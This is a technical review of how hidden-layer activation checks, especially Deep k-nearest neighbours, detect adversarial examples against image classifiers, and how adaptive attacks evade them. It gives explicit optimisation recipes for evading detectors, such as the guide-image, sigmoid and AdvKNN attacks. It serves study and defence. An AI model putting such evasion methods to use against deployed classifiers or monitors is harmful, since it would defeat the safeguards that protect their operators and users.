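# Checking a neural network's internal activations against its predicted label to detect adversarial examples

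## What the checks look for and how they are tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. A classifier here means a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of object or programs into harmless and malicious. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that an image classifier had labelled "panda" and changed its pixels by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The classifier then labelled it "gibbon", although the two pictures look the same to a person. Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that a malware classifier is useless if a malicious file can be slightly edited so that it still works but is labelled "benign".

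Defenders can try to harden the classifier, usually by adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training and training the classifier to label them correctly. This is the standard baseline. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) reached 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training still holds up in tests, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), but it scales poorly with model size and lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Defenders can instead leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, a component that accepts or rejects each input. One family of detectors tests whether the activations in the classifier's hidden layers support its predicted label.

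### Layers, activations and representations

A small network that reads handwritten digits can serve as an example. Its input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format used in the standard MNIST dataset, given as 784 numbers between 0 and 1. These pass through a hidden layer of 100 neurons, then one of 50, then ten outputs, one per digit. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output is the neuron's activation. The 100 activations of the first hidden layer form its representation of the image, which can be treated as a point in 100-dimensional space. Finally, the softmax function turns the ten raw output scores (the logits) into probabilities, and the digit with the highest probability becomes the label.

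Suppose someone alters an image of a 4 so that the network labels it 9. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that a faint change can do this because its effects on a neuron add up across hundreds of pixels. If the attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by ε, the neuron's total grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. If every weight in the digit network's first layer has a size of 0.05 and ε is 0.1, the total grows by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.9. Random noise of the same strength moves it by only about 0.14, because its effects mostly cancel out.

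The output probabilities are little help in detecting that an adversarial example has fooled a network. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by up to 0.25 and fooled one network on 89.4% of images, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. This is why researchers are interested in the layers before the output.

### The shared premise

An attacker can alter an image of a 4 so that a network labels it 9. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) argue in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* that, since the image starts in its correct class, some layer must move it out. The activations somewhere in the network should therefore be inconsistent with the label, and a defender who compares the two should be able to detect the attack.

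Although the argument establishes that a change takes place, the change may be hard to see, because it may build up a little at each layer with no single step that looks abnormal. The attacker also controls the input. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that alters an input until its representation at some inner layer matches that of a genuine image of another class. Suppose an attacker alters a 4 to match a real 9 at the digit network's first hidden layer. If the match is close, every later layer will also look like that of an ordinary 9, because each layer computes only from the one before it. The remaining traces of the 4 are in the pixels, which a check on hidden layers does not cover. False alarms are also possible, because a carelessly written 4 that the network misreads as a 9 without any attack fits the premise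 just as well as an attack does.

Detectors built on this premise take one of two forms. The first, a proximity check, tests whether an input's representation lies close to those of training examples of the predicted class. For the altered 4, it would compare the 100 activations of the first hidden layer with those of the training images and check whether the nearest images are 9s. Papernot and McDaniel's method does this at every layer, while other methods measure the distance to a class average.

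A path-consistency check looks instead at which neurons, or which layer-by-layer states, led to the label. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (Qiu, Leng and colleagues, 2019) traces an image's activation path, the neurons and connections that contributed most to its label. It then compares this path with the class path, which is the union of the activation paths of correctly classified training images of that class. The altered 4 might reach the output "9" through connections that real 9s seldom activate.

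A distance check and a path check can disagree about the same image. Distance adds up differences over all the neurons in a layer, so a few neurons with unusual activations may barely change the total. This kind of path records only which neurons and connections belong to it, so an image that activates the usual neurons at unusual strengths may pass the check.

### Scoring a detector

Most of these detectors give each input a suspicion score and reject inputs that score above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so researchers usually fix the false positive rate first. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) sets the threshold for each class at the 95th percentile of scores on unaltered images, which rejects about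 5% of them, and then counts how many attacks score above it.

The share of attacks a detector catches and the share of ordinary images it wrongly rejects mean little without each other. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that one early type of detector could catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10 only by also rejecting 40% of ordinary images.

AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false positive rate, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It depends on the attack as well as the detector. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) scored 0.982 against one standard attack on CIFAR-10 and 0.880 against another. A detector with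 an AUC well above 0.5 can still do worse than chance at a particular threshold. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector had an AUC of 0.65, but at the threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary images it caught 2.7% of the attacks, fewer than the 5% expected from rejecting images at random.

Because attacks are rare, a detector with a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate can still flag far more ordinary inputs than attacks. If 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are attacks, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary inputs would flag 95 attacks and 9,999 ordinary inputs.

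| | Number | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary inputs | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| All inputs | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 (0.94%) are real attacks. A reviewer will go through about 105 false alarms for each real one. The false positive rate would have to fall to roughly one in 10,500 for half the alarms to be real.

Published tests seldom resemble this example. Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) test their path-type detector, *NeuroTrace*, on CIFAR-10 with 200 ordinary and 200 adversarial inputs per attack. On such a set, the detector in the table would raise 190 true alarms and 2 false ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be correct. The smallest nonzero false positive rate that 200 ordinary inputs can show is one in 200, which is far too coarse for a system that handles a million inputs. They do report the detection rate at 1% false positives, which is more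 useful to a defender than accuracy on a balanced set, though 1% was already too high in the example above.

### Budgets and the standard attacks

"Altered slightly" needs a measure. Write δ for the list of changes to the pixels. Two norms, or ways of giving δ a single size, account for most of the work:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(Σ δᵢ²).

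If an attacker changes all 784 pixels of the digit image by 0.1, the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 0.1 and the ℓ2 norm is 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black to white makes both norms 1. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm an attack may reach. Researchers use these norms by convention to make results comparable, though neither tracks human vision exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede.

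Results are comparable only at equal perturbation budgets. Vashagh and Razavi-Far allow an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, about 0.03. Ben Hmida and Khan allow up to 0.3 on the same CIFAR-10 images, nearly ten times as much, and call it a strong regime meant as a stress test. A larger budget helps an attacker who is trying to evade a detector, but it may make other attacks easier to detect, since a larger perturbation can leave a more obvious trace in the hidden layers.

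The attacks that recur in this literature all use the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower a chosen quantity. That quantity is usually the classifier's loss L, which grows as the classifier's prediction moves away from the correct label y.

- **FGSM** (fast gradient sign method), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one full-sized step that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).
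- **BIM** (basic iterative method), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many small FGSM steps and clips the image back into the budget after each.
- **PGD** (projected gradient descent), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, runs the same loop from a random starting point inside the budget, often with several restarts.
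- **CW**, from Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t, by minimising ‖x′ − x‖² + c·g(x′), where g falls as the logit for t pulls ahead of the others.

FGSM takes little compute but is a weak attack, so success against it alone is little evidence that a defense works. PGD and CW test a classifier much more rigorously. In their standard form, however, none of the four attacks is designed to evade a detector.

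### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attack targets the classifier and ignores the detector. Carlini and Wagner treat resisting such attacks as the minimum requirement for a detector, so one that fails needs no further testing. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence to defeat both the classifier and the detector. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) add in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that the attacker builds the attack after the defender has fully specified the defence, and that if the defender then changes anything, the attacker can revise the attack.

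"White-box" causes more confusion because it describes an attacker who knows the model's parameters without specifying whether that model is the classifier or the detector. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) separates knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of the detector. Plain PGD uses the classifier's gradients and ignores the detector, so it is both white-box and oblivious. When a results table lists FGSM and PGD under "white-box attacks", as Ben Hmida and Khan's does, the heading refers to the classifier and does not by itself mean that anyone attacked the detector.

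An adaptive attacker who knows how the defender built the detector, but not its parameters, can train a substitute on similar data, create adversarial images that fool the substitute, and try them on the real detector. Adversarial examples often transfer between models in this way.

### Adding the detector to the attack

With full knowledge the recipe is short. Let s(x′) be the detector's suspicion score. The attacker searches for an image that solves

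minimise L(x′, t) + λ·s(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Here L(x′, t) is small when the classifier gives the wrong label t, and λ sets the weight given to evading the detector. For the altered 4, each step now changes the pixels to make the output more like "9" and the hidden-layer activations more like those of a 9. The attacker raises λ if the image fools the network but the detector flags it, and lowers λ if the label reverts to 4.

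In an early example, Carlini and Wagner studied a detector that was a separate network. They combined it with the classifier by adding an extra class that scores highest whenever the detector flags the input, then ran the CW attack on the combined model. On MNIST, the attack succeeded every time and needed about 10% more distortion than against an undefended classifier.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far applied the approach to several detectors, attacking each through its own score. One was a simple proximity check that measures distance from the class average. On CIFAR-10, it accepted every successful adversarial image and had an AUC of 0.006. An AUC this far below 0.5 means the adversarial images scored as more typical of their false class than ordinary images did of their true class, because the optimiser had kept lowering the score well past the threshold. Their own detector, a second network trained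 against this kind of attack, had an AUC of 0.79 but still accepted 57% of the successful adversarial images.

All this requires s to have a useful gradient, which many of the checks do not provide. A count of nearest neighbours jumps from one whole number to the next, and a neuron is either on an activation path or off it, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the score unchanged. The attacker then needs a surrogate loss, a smooth function that falls when the real score falls. Tramèr and colleagues found that one such surrogate, matching the representation of a genuine 9, was effective against many detectors. A poor choice of surrogate can make a weak defence look strong, and Carlini and Wagner report that the most obvious loss function often did this. Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already come with an adaptive evaluation.

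## Deep k-nearest neighbours: comparing an input with training examples at every layer

Deep k-nearest neighbours, which Papernot and McDaniel proposed in 2018, finds the training images nearest to an input at every layer of a trained network and looks up their labels. The training data support a label if nearly all of these images share it. Support is weak when the labels are mixed or change from one layer to the next.

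The method goes slightly beyond detection by replacing the network's label with its own. It also gives each input a credibility score, and a defender can reject inputs with low scores. The network needs no retraining, so a defender can add the method to any existing classifier.

### Finding and counting the neighbours

The defender first runs every training image through the network and stores its representation at each layer, along with its label. This takes a lot of space. The first layer of Papernot and McDaniel's MNIST network outputs 12,544 numbers per image (64 filters at 14 × 14 positions), so storing that layer's output alone for 60,000 training images takes about 3 GB at four bytes per number.

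When a new input x arrives, the network computes its representation at each of its l layers. At each layer the method then looks for the k training images with the highest cosine similarity to x. For two representations u and v, this is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. It ignores their lengths, so doubling every activation in a layer would leave the neighbours unchanged.

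Comparing x with all 60,000 images at every layer would be slow, so Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors tend to share one. A simple scheme for cosine similarity draws random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane a vector lies on. Two vectors separated by a small angle usually have the same record. The search then covers only the images in x's bucket, so it may occasionally miss a true neighbour.

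Write Ω_λ for the list of the k neighbours' labels at layer λ. For any candidate label j, the nonconformity of x is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have some other label:

α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j}|, with λ running from 1 to l.

It is 0 if every neighbour has label j and l·k if none does.

Take an invented network with three layers, and let k be 5. An attacker has altered an image whose true label is B so that the network labels it A. The fifteen neighbours have these labels:

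| Layer | Labelled A | Labelled B | Differ from A | Differ from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The nonconformity is 6 for the wrong label, A, and 9 for the true label, B. The image still lies among the Bs at the first layer, but by the third it lies entirely among the As.

### Turning the count into a credibility

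Whether 6 dissenting neighbours out of 15 is a lot depends on how many an ordinary image has. To find out, the defender sets aside some labelled images that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and computes the nonconformity of each one for its true label. Call the resulting list of scores A. The empirical p-value of label j is the share of calibration scores that are at least as large as the new input's:

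p_j(x) = |{α ∈ A : α ≥ α(x, j)}| / |A|

The method has three outputs:

- The prediction is the label with the largest p-value.
- The credibility is that largest p-value.
- The confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value.

Suppose the calibration set in the invented example has ten images, with scores 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 7. Only one of these is at least 6, so label A has a p-value of 0.1. None reaches 9, so label B has a p-value of 0. The method outputs A, which is wrong, with a credibility of 0.1. A clean image with only one neighbour whose label differs from the prediction would have a credibility of 0.7, because seven of the ten scores are at least 1. A defender who rejects every input with a credibility below 0.2 would stop the attack and accept the clean image.

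Confidence doesn't reveal the error here, because no label other than A has a p-value above 0 and the method's confidence in the wrong answer is therefore 1. Confidence and credibility both come from conformal prediction, a statistical framework that attaches error guarantees to a classifier's output. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, give a real example in which a classifier labelled a handwritten 6 as a 4 with a confidence of 98.93% and a credibility of 1.43%. Every label fitted the image badly, but 4 fitted it slightly less badly than the rest. High confidence means only that the other labels fit poorly, while low credibility is a sign that the input may be unlike anything in the training set.

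*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines credibility equivalently as the lowest error level ε at which no label has a p-value above ε.

Calibration does not affect which label wins, because the formula compares every candidate label with the same list of scores. The label with the fewest dissenting neighbours always has the largest p-value, although labels can tie. The prediction is in effect a vote among all l·k neighbours, with every layer weighted equally, and A wins the example by nine votes to six. The total also ignores the order of the layers. By Papernot and McDaniel's argument, an attack should make the neighbours shift from B to A between the early and later layers, as they do in the example, but an image with two dissenting neighbours at every layer would have the same nonconformity of 6.

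Calibration limits false alarms. An ordinary input is equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration scores, so the p-value of its true label falls below a threshold t at most about a fraction t of the time. The input's credibility is at least as large as that p-value, so a defender who rejects inputs with credibility below 0.05 should reject no more than about 5% of ordinary inputs. Gammerman and Vovk prove the exact bound for a p-value that also counts the new input among the scores, which would raise A's p-value in the example from 1/10 to 2/11.

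Their proof assumes that new inputs come independently from the same distribution as the old ones. An attacker deliberately breaks this assumption, so the guarantee covers the false positive rate but not the detection rate. The number of calibration images also limits how low a false positive rate can be guaranteed. With 750 images, even a defender who rejects only inputs with a credibility of zero can guarantee no better than about one false alarm in 751 ordinary inputs, whereas the earlier example of rare attacks required about one in 10,500.

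### Accuracy on clean and adversarial images

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST, SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers from Google Street View) and GTSRB (colour photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes). Their networks were small, with three convolutional layers followed by one fully connected layer, or two for GTSRB. They chose k = 75 after searching over possible values, so each MNIST prediction uses 75 neighbours from each of four layers, 300 in total. They took the calibration images from the test data, 750 each for MNIST and SVHN and 850 for GTSRB, and left them out of the evaluation.

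The table gives the share of images that the network alone and the full method each labelled correctly. The budgets are limits on the ℓ∞ norm of the change to the image. CW has no budget because it searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

| Dataset | Images | Budget | Network alone | Deep k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean | – | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| | FGSM | 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
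| | BIM | 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| | CW | – | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | Clean | – | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| | FGSM | 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| | BIM | 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| | CW | – | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | Clean | – | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| | FGSM | 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| | BIM | 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| | CW | – | 3.0% | 74.5% |

On clean images, the vote among neighbours is about as accurate as the network. On adversarial images, its accuracy depends heavily on the attack. BIM and CW both reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 0.7%, but the vote gave the right label for 94.4% of the CW images and only 16.8% of the BIM images.

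This does not show that the method is strong against CW in general, because Papernot and McDaniel ran CW with its margin parameter κ at 0, which lets the attack stop as soon as the wrong label has any lead in the output. Such an image has barely crossed the boundary between two classes, and most of its neighbours in the hidden layers still have the true label and outvote those with the wrong one. BIM keeps raising the loss for as long as its steps and budget allow, and Papernot and McDaniel suggest that its images take on some real characteristics of the wrong class. They report no CW results with a larger margin, which would have been a harder test.

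### How the neighbours change from layer to layer

To see where attacks take effect, Papernot and McDaniel counted the different labels among the 75 neighbours at each layer. The number fell towards the output for both clean and adversarial images, as the representations became more specialised for telling the classes apart. In the lower layers, however, adversarial images had neighbours from more classes than clean images did. Fewer of their neighbours had the label that the network finally gave, especially with the CW attack.

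Papernot and Frosst (2019), in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, show the same thing with an interactive example in which the reader gradually strengthens an attack on one image. The image moves among training points of the wrong class first at the output layer, then at the layer below, and last at the first layer. The early layers can therefore still contribute votes for the true class, which is how the method can correct some labels.

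### The case for credibility

The method did poorly on accuracy against BIM, still mislabelling 83.2% of the MNIST images and 86.4% of the traffic signs. Papernot and McDaniel claim that these wrong labels come with low credibility, so a defender can identify most of them. Papernot and Frosst say explicitly that the network has not changed and that they do not claim it has become robust.

The evidence for this claim is mostly in charts. On the traffic signs, most adversarial images had a credibility below 0.5, and the scores in the chart for BIM peak at around 0.2. The network's softmax probability for the wrong label was often above 0.9 under FGSM and BIM. When an adversarial image did have high credibility, the method had usually recovered its true label.

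Papernot and McDaniel also tried images that nobody had attacked but that lay outside the training data. An MNIST network should give low scores to letters, or to digits turned through 45 degrees, and an SVHN network should do the same for photographs of animals and vehicles. Mean credibility was lower than the mean softmax probability in all four cases:

| Network | Unfamiliar images | Mean softmax probability | Mean credibility |
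|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters in computer fonts | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

High credibility also helped to find questionable labels in the test data. Papernot and McDaniel searched the MNIST and SVHN test sets for images whose official label differed from the method's high-credibility prediction. They found several whose official label was wrong or debatable, including a 4 labelled as a 9.

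These results do not give a detection rate, because Papernot and McDaniel set no threshold for rejection and report neither a false positive rate nor an AUC. Credibility is a p-value, so a defender who rejected every input with a credibility "below 0.5" could lose up to half of all ordinary inputs. The comparison with softmax shows that credibility is the better signal, but not that it is good enough to use.

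In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt the method for MNIST with the same network and k. Clean images had a mean credibility of 0.66, and about 55% of them scored between 0.9 and 1. A credibility threshold of 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.83% to 91.15%. This loss of 7.7 points is within the roughly 10% that calibration allows, but it is large for a dataset on which the network alone gets more than 99% right.

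### Results as a detector

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, noticed that the 2018 paper had never defined a detector, and built one from it to compare with their own. They computed the p-values for ordinary and adversarial images and trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to tell the two apart. The classifier under attack was ResNet-34, a much deeper network than any in the original tests. The attacks were all oblivious. These are the AUCs for the three attacks closest to those of 2018:

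| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| SVHN | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. Of the six attacks that Cohen and colleagues tried, CW was again the easiest to detect on all three datasets. PGD, which is BIM with a random start, was much harder. The same pattern appeared in different networks and with a different measure, which makes it less likely that the 2018 gap between CW and BIM was a quirk of small networks.

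These figures use only the last hidden layer. Cohen and colleagues report "very poor results", without giving numbers, when they applied the method to all the layers, as it was designed to be used. Part of the reason may be that the method weights every layer equally. In a network with dozens of layers, many of the neighbours come from early layers, where images of different classes lie close together, and their votes may outweigh the more informative ones from layers near the output. Papernot and McDaniel's networks had only four or five layers, so the problem might not have appeared.

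*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) also compared deep k-nearest neighbours with other detectors on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. The method did well in some cases and failed in others, as did two rival detectors, one of them based on distance to a class average. The paper's own detector, which outperformed deep k-nearest neighbours in almost all cases, also counts the labels of nearest neighbours but tests each layer separately before combining the results. The neighbour counts therefore seem to contain useful information, and simply adding them up across layers seems to lose some of it.

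Retraining the network can also improve the method by making its representations better suited to a neighbour search. Papernot and Frosst describe experiments, carried out with colleagues, that added a term to the training loss to pull images of different classes closer together in the hidden layers, while the output layer still had to separate them. On SVHN, credibility then tracked accuracy on adversarial images more closely than before, although one might have expected tighter clustering within each class to help instead. Papernot and Frosst suspect that such a network learns features that several classes share, and that an unfamiliar input, which has none of them, lands further from the training data. Retraining does sacrifice one advantage of the method, that it works on an existing network without changing it.

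### The guide-image attack

Papernot and McDaniel tested their method against an attacker who knows about it, which many proposals of the time did not do. Such an attacker has to change the labels of the neighbours as well as the output. Their attack matches representations, as described earlier, and follows *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016), which calls the image to be matched the "guide". In one test on a large photograph classifier, Sabour, Cao and colleagues changed no pixel by more than 10 steps out of 255, and 95% of the altered images took on the guide's label. However, they targeted a layer near the output in that test, and they allowed larger changes for layers near the input.

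To fool a check that covers every layer, Papernot and McDaniel aimed at the first, since a match there carries through to the rest. Write f₁ for the first layer's output, x for the original image and x_g for the guide. The attacker solves

minimise ‖f₁(x′) − f₁(x_g)‖ subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

They assumed that the attacker has the defender's training set. They chose a guide image from another class, picking the one whose first-layer representation was closest to that of x to minimize the distance the attack had to cover.

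The attack counted as successful if the method's vote gave an image a label other than its original one. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with a budget of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images with a budget of 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel do not report how credible those wrong labels were, so the figures do not show how often the attack would have passed a threshold on credibility.

Papernot and McDaniel argue that the attack's 70% success rate does not mean the method failed. They print a grid of images from successful attacks, taken in test-set order, and write that each is either ambiguous or altered so much that a person would now see the wrong digit. If an attack has turned a 3 into an 8, "8" is the right answer and the method has made no mistake. They take these images as evidence that an attacker can no longer rely on the network to amplify a faint change layer by layer, and has to alter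 what the picture shows.

They also conclude that robustness needs a definition closer to human perception. If a budget of 0.3 is large enough to turn one digit into another, a classifier that gives the same label to every image within the budget will sometimes be wrong. With malware, a tester can run the altered file in a virtual machine to see whether it still does harm, rather than judging by eye.

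The argument is sound, but its evidence is limited to a grid of images that the authors judged themselves. They report no test in which other people labelled the images, so the share of the 70% that had truly changed class is unknown. Papernot and Frosst later made the claim more cautiously, calling "many" of the images ambiguous. Sitawarin and Wagner repeated the guide-image attack on MNIST and also tested a new attack of their own. They found that changes limited by the ℓ∞ norm, the kind used in 2018, usually spread over the whole image without noticeably altering its meaning, while changes limited by the ℓ2 norm altered it more often.

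The attack was also weaker than it could have been. It alters the input to match one guide image's entire first-layer representation, although the label depends only on which class supplies the most neighbours. Sitawarin and Wagner's own attack moves the input's representation towards those of many training images at every layer, and it fooled the method far more often.

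## Attacks on Deep k-nearest neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel tested their method with an attack that took the neighbour search into account, and it fooled the method on 19.6% of MNIST images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. BIM, which ignores the defence, did far better with a smaller budget, reducing the method's accuracy to 16.8% at 0.25. This suggests that the first attack's low success rate was due more to its own weakness than to the strength of the defence. Sitawarin and Wagner published a better attack a year later.

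### Why a vote has no gradient

The standard attacks all follow a gradient, and a neighbour vote does not have a useful one. Suppose that at some layer the 75th nearest training image is at a distance of 0.60 from the input, and the attacker wants a 9 at 0.63 to become one of the 75 neighbours. A small change to one pixel may reduce the 9's distance to 0.629, but the neighbours and the score stay the same. The vote changes only when the 9 becomes closer than the 75th image, and then it jumps by a whole unit.

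*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) describes how a k-nearest-neighbour classifier divides space into flat-sided cells, one for each set of k training points that can be the k nearest. The classifier's output is constant within each cell, so the gradient is zero there and undefined at borders where the label changes. An attacker can instead search the cells directly for the closest one with a different label, and for k = 1 this finds the smallest change that alters the label. For larger k the search quickly becomes impractical. With 2,000 training images and k = 5, there are about 265 trillion sets of five, although many of their cells are empty. The search also requires flat-sided cells, and sides that are flat in a hidden layer's space are generally not flat in pixel space.

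An attacker can instead replace the vote with a smooth function, so that every small change to the input slightly changes the output. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) did this for k = 1 by giving every training image a share of the vote proportional to e^(−d²), where d is its distance from the input. An attack on Deep k-nearest neighbours needs a different function, because the defence counts 75 neighbours at each of several layers and ignores everything further away.

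### The sigmoid attack

Sitawarin and Wagner used the sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−αu)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as u goes from negative to positive. The attacker picks m training images x₁, …, x_m as guides and looks for the altered image x′ that solves

minimise Σ_λ Σ_i w_i · σ(‖f_λ(x_i) − f_λ(x′)‖ − η_λ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. The terms are as follows:

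- ‖f_λ(x_i) − f_λ(x′)‖ is the distance between a guide and the altered image at layer λ. Both representations have their length scaled to 1, so that ranking by distance agrees with ranking by cosine similarity.
- η_λ is an estimate of how close a training image must be to count as a neighbour at that layer. Sitawarin and Wagner fixed it in advance at the average distance from a training image to its own k-th neighbour.
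- σ turns the hard rule "inside the threshold or not" into a gradual one. They set its steepness, α, to 4. As α grows, the sigmoid approaches the original step.
- w_i is 1 if the guide belongs to the wrong class that the attacker wants and −1 otherwise, so minimising the sum pulls the first kind of guide closer and pushes the others away.
- The sum over λ adds up the layers with equal weight, as the method itself does.

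With a threshold of 0.6, a guide at a distance of 1.1 contributes 0.88 to the sum, one at 0.6 contributes 0.5 and one at 0.1 contributes 0.12. The curve is steepest at the threshold, so the attack focuses on reducing the distance to guides that are about to become neighbours, and much less on guides that already are.

In their experiments, Sitawarin and Wagner chose 75 guides from one wrong class, taking those closest to the original image at the first layer. Every w_i was therefore 1, so the attack did not push the image away from its true class.

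This objective is much easier to satisfy than the one Papernot and McDaniel gave their attacker, who had to reproduce all 12,544 first-layer activations of a single guide image. The true class loses as soon as another class has more of the 300 votes. If only two classes receive votes, 151 are enough, and they can come from any images of the wrong class and any mixture of layers. Sitawarin and Wagner call the assumption behind the original attack "excessively strict".

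Papernot and McDaniel had reasoned that an attacker needs to make the method find neighbours of the wrong class at the first layer. Sitawarin and Wagner give an example of an attack that succeeded without this. They altered an image of a 6 so that the method labelled it a 5, although its nearest neighbours at the first layer were still mostly 6s. At the last layer, almost all of them were 5s.

### Results on MNIST

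Sitawarin and Wagner attacked 9,250 test images from MNIST, which they chose because earlier research suggested it is harder to attack than other datasets. The table compares their attack with the guide-image attack, first at the same ℓ∞ budget and then at roughly the same ℓ2 norm. Except in the first row, the last two columns are averages over the images that fooled the method.

| Attack | Limit on the change | Accuracy | Mean ℓ2 change | Mean credibility |
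|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.83% | – | 0.66 |
| Guide image | ℓ∞ of 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Sigmoid | ℓ∞ of 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Guide image | ℓ2 of about 3.5 | 50.04% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid | ℓ2 of about 3.5 | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.38 |

The sigmoid attack reduced accuracy to zero at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the same budget Papernot and McDaniel had used. The ℓ∞ changes seldom made the digit look like a different one, so the 2018 argument that a successful attack must change what the image shows does not apply to these images.

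The remaining measure is credibility, the share of calibration images that fit their labels no better than the input fits its predicted label. Most of the adversarial images scored below 0.1, so a defender could reject every input below that threshold. Doing so lowers clean accuracy to 91.15% and still accepts 28% of the adversarial images made with a budget of 0.2 and 43% of those made with a budget of 0.3. Every image gets a wrong label at the larger budget, so the defender accepts a wrong label in 43% of those attempts.

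Sitawarin and Wagner did not design the attack to raise credibility. They suggest that simple tuning, such as using more guides or steps, might raise it further. They also expect a credibility threshold to reject more clean images of house numbers and traffic signs, because more of those images have low credibility.

### Other ways to smooth the vote

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a small network, *AdvKNN*, to imitate the nearest-neighbour vote. It takes the representation at one layer and predicts what share of the neighbours has each label. Unlike the vote, the network is differentiable, so FGSM or BIM can use its gradient. Li and colleagues trained it mainly on the full set of shares, because a network that learned only the winning label would end up much like the original classifier.

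With the budgets of the 2018 tests, BIM guided by this network reduced the accuracy of deep k-nearest neighbours on MNIST to about 6%, compared with 16.8% for plain BIM, which ignores the defence. On SVHN, accuracy was 10.2% under the guided attack and 17.9% under plain BIM. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it was 12.9% and 16.3% respectively.

Li and colleagues' adversarial images had a mean credibility of 0.46 at a mean ℓ2 change of about 3.0, compared with 0.10 for the sigmoid attack at its ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. In one test, a credibility threshold of 0.5 caught 71% of the adversarial images but also rejected 48% of the clean ones.

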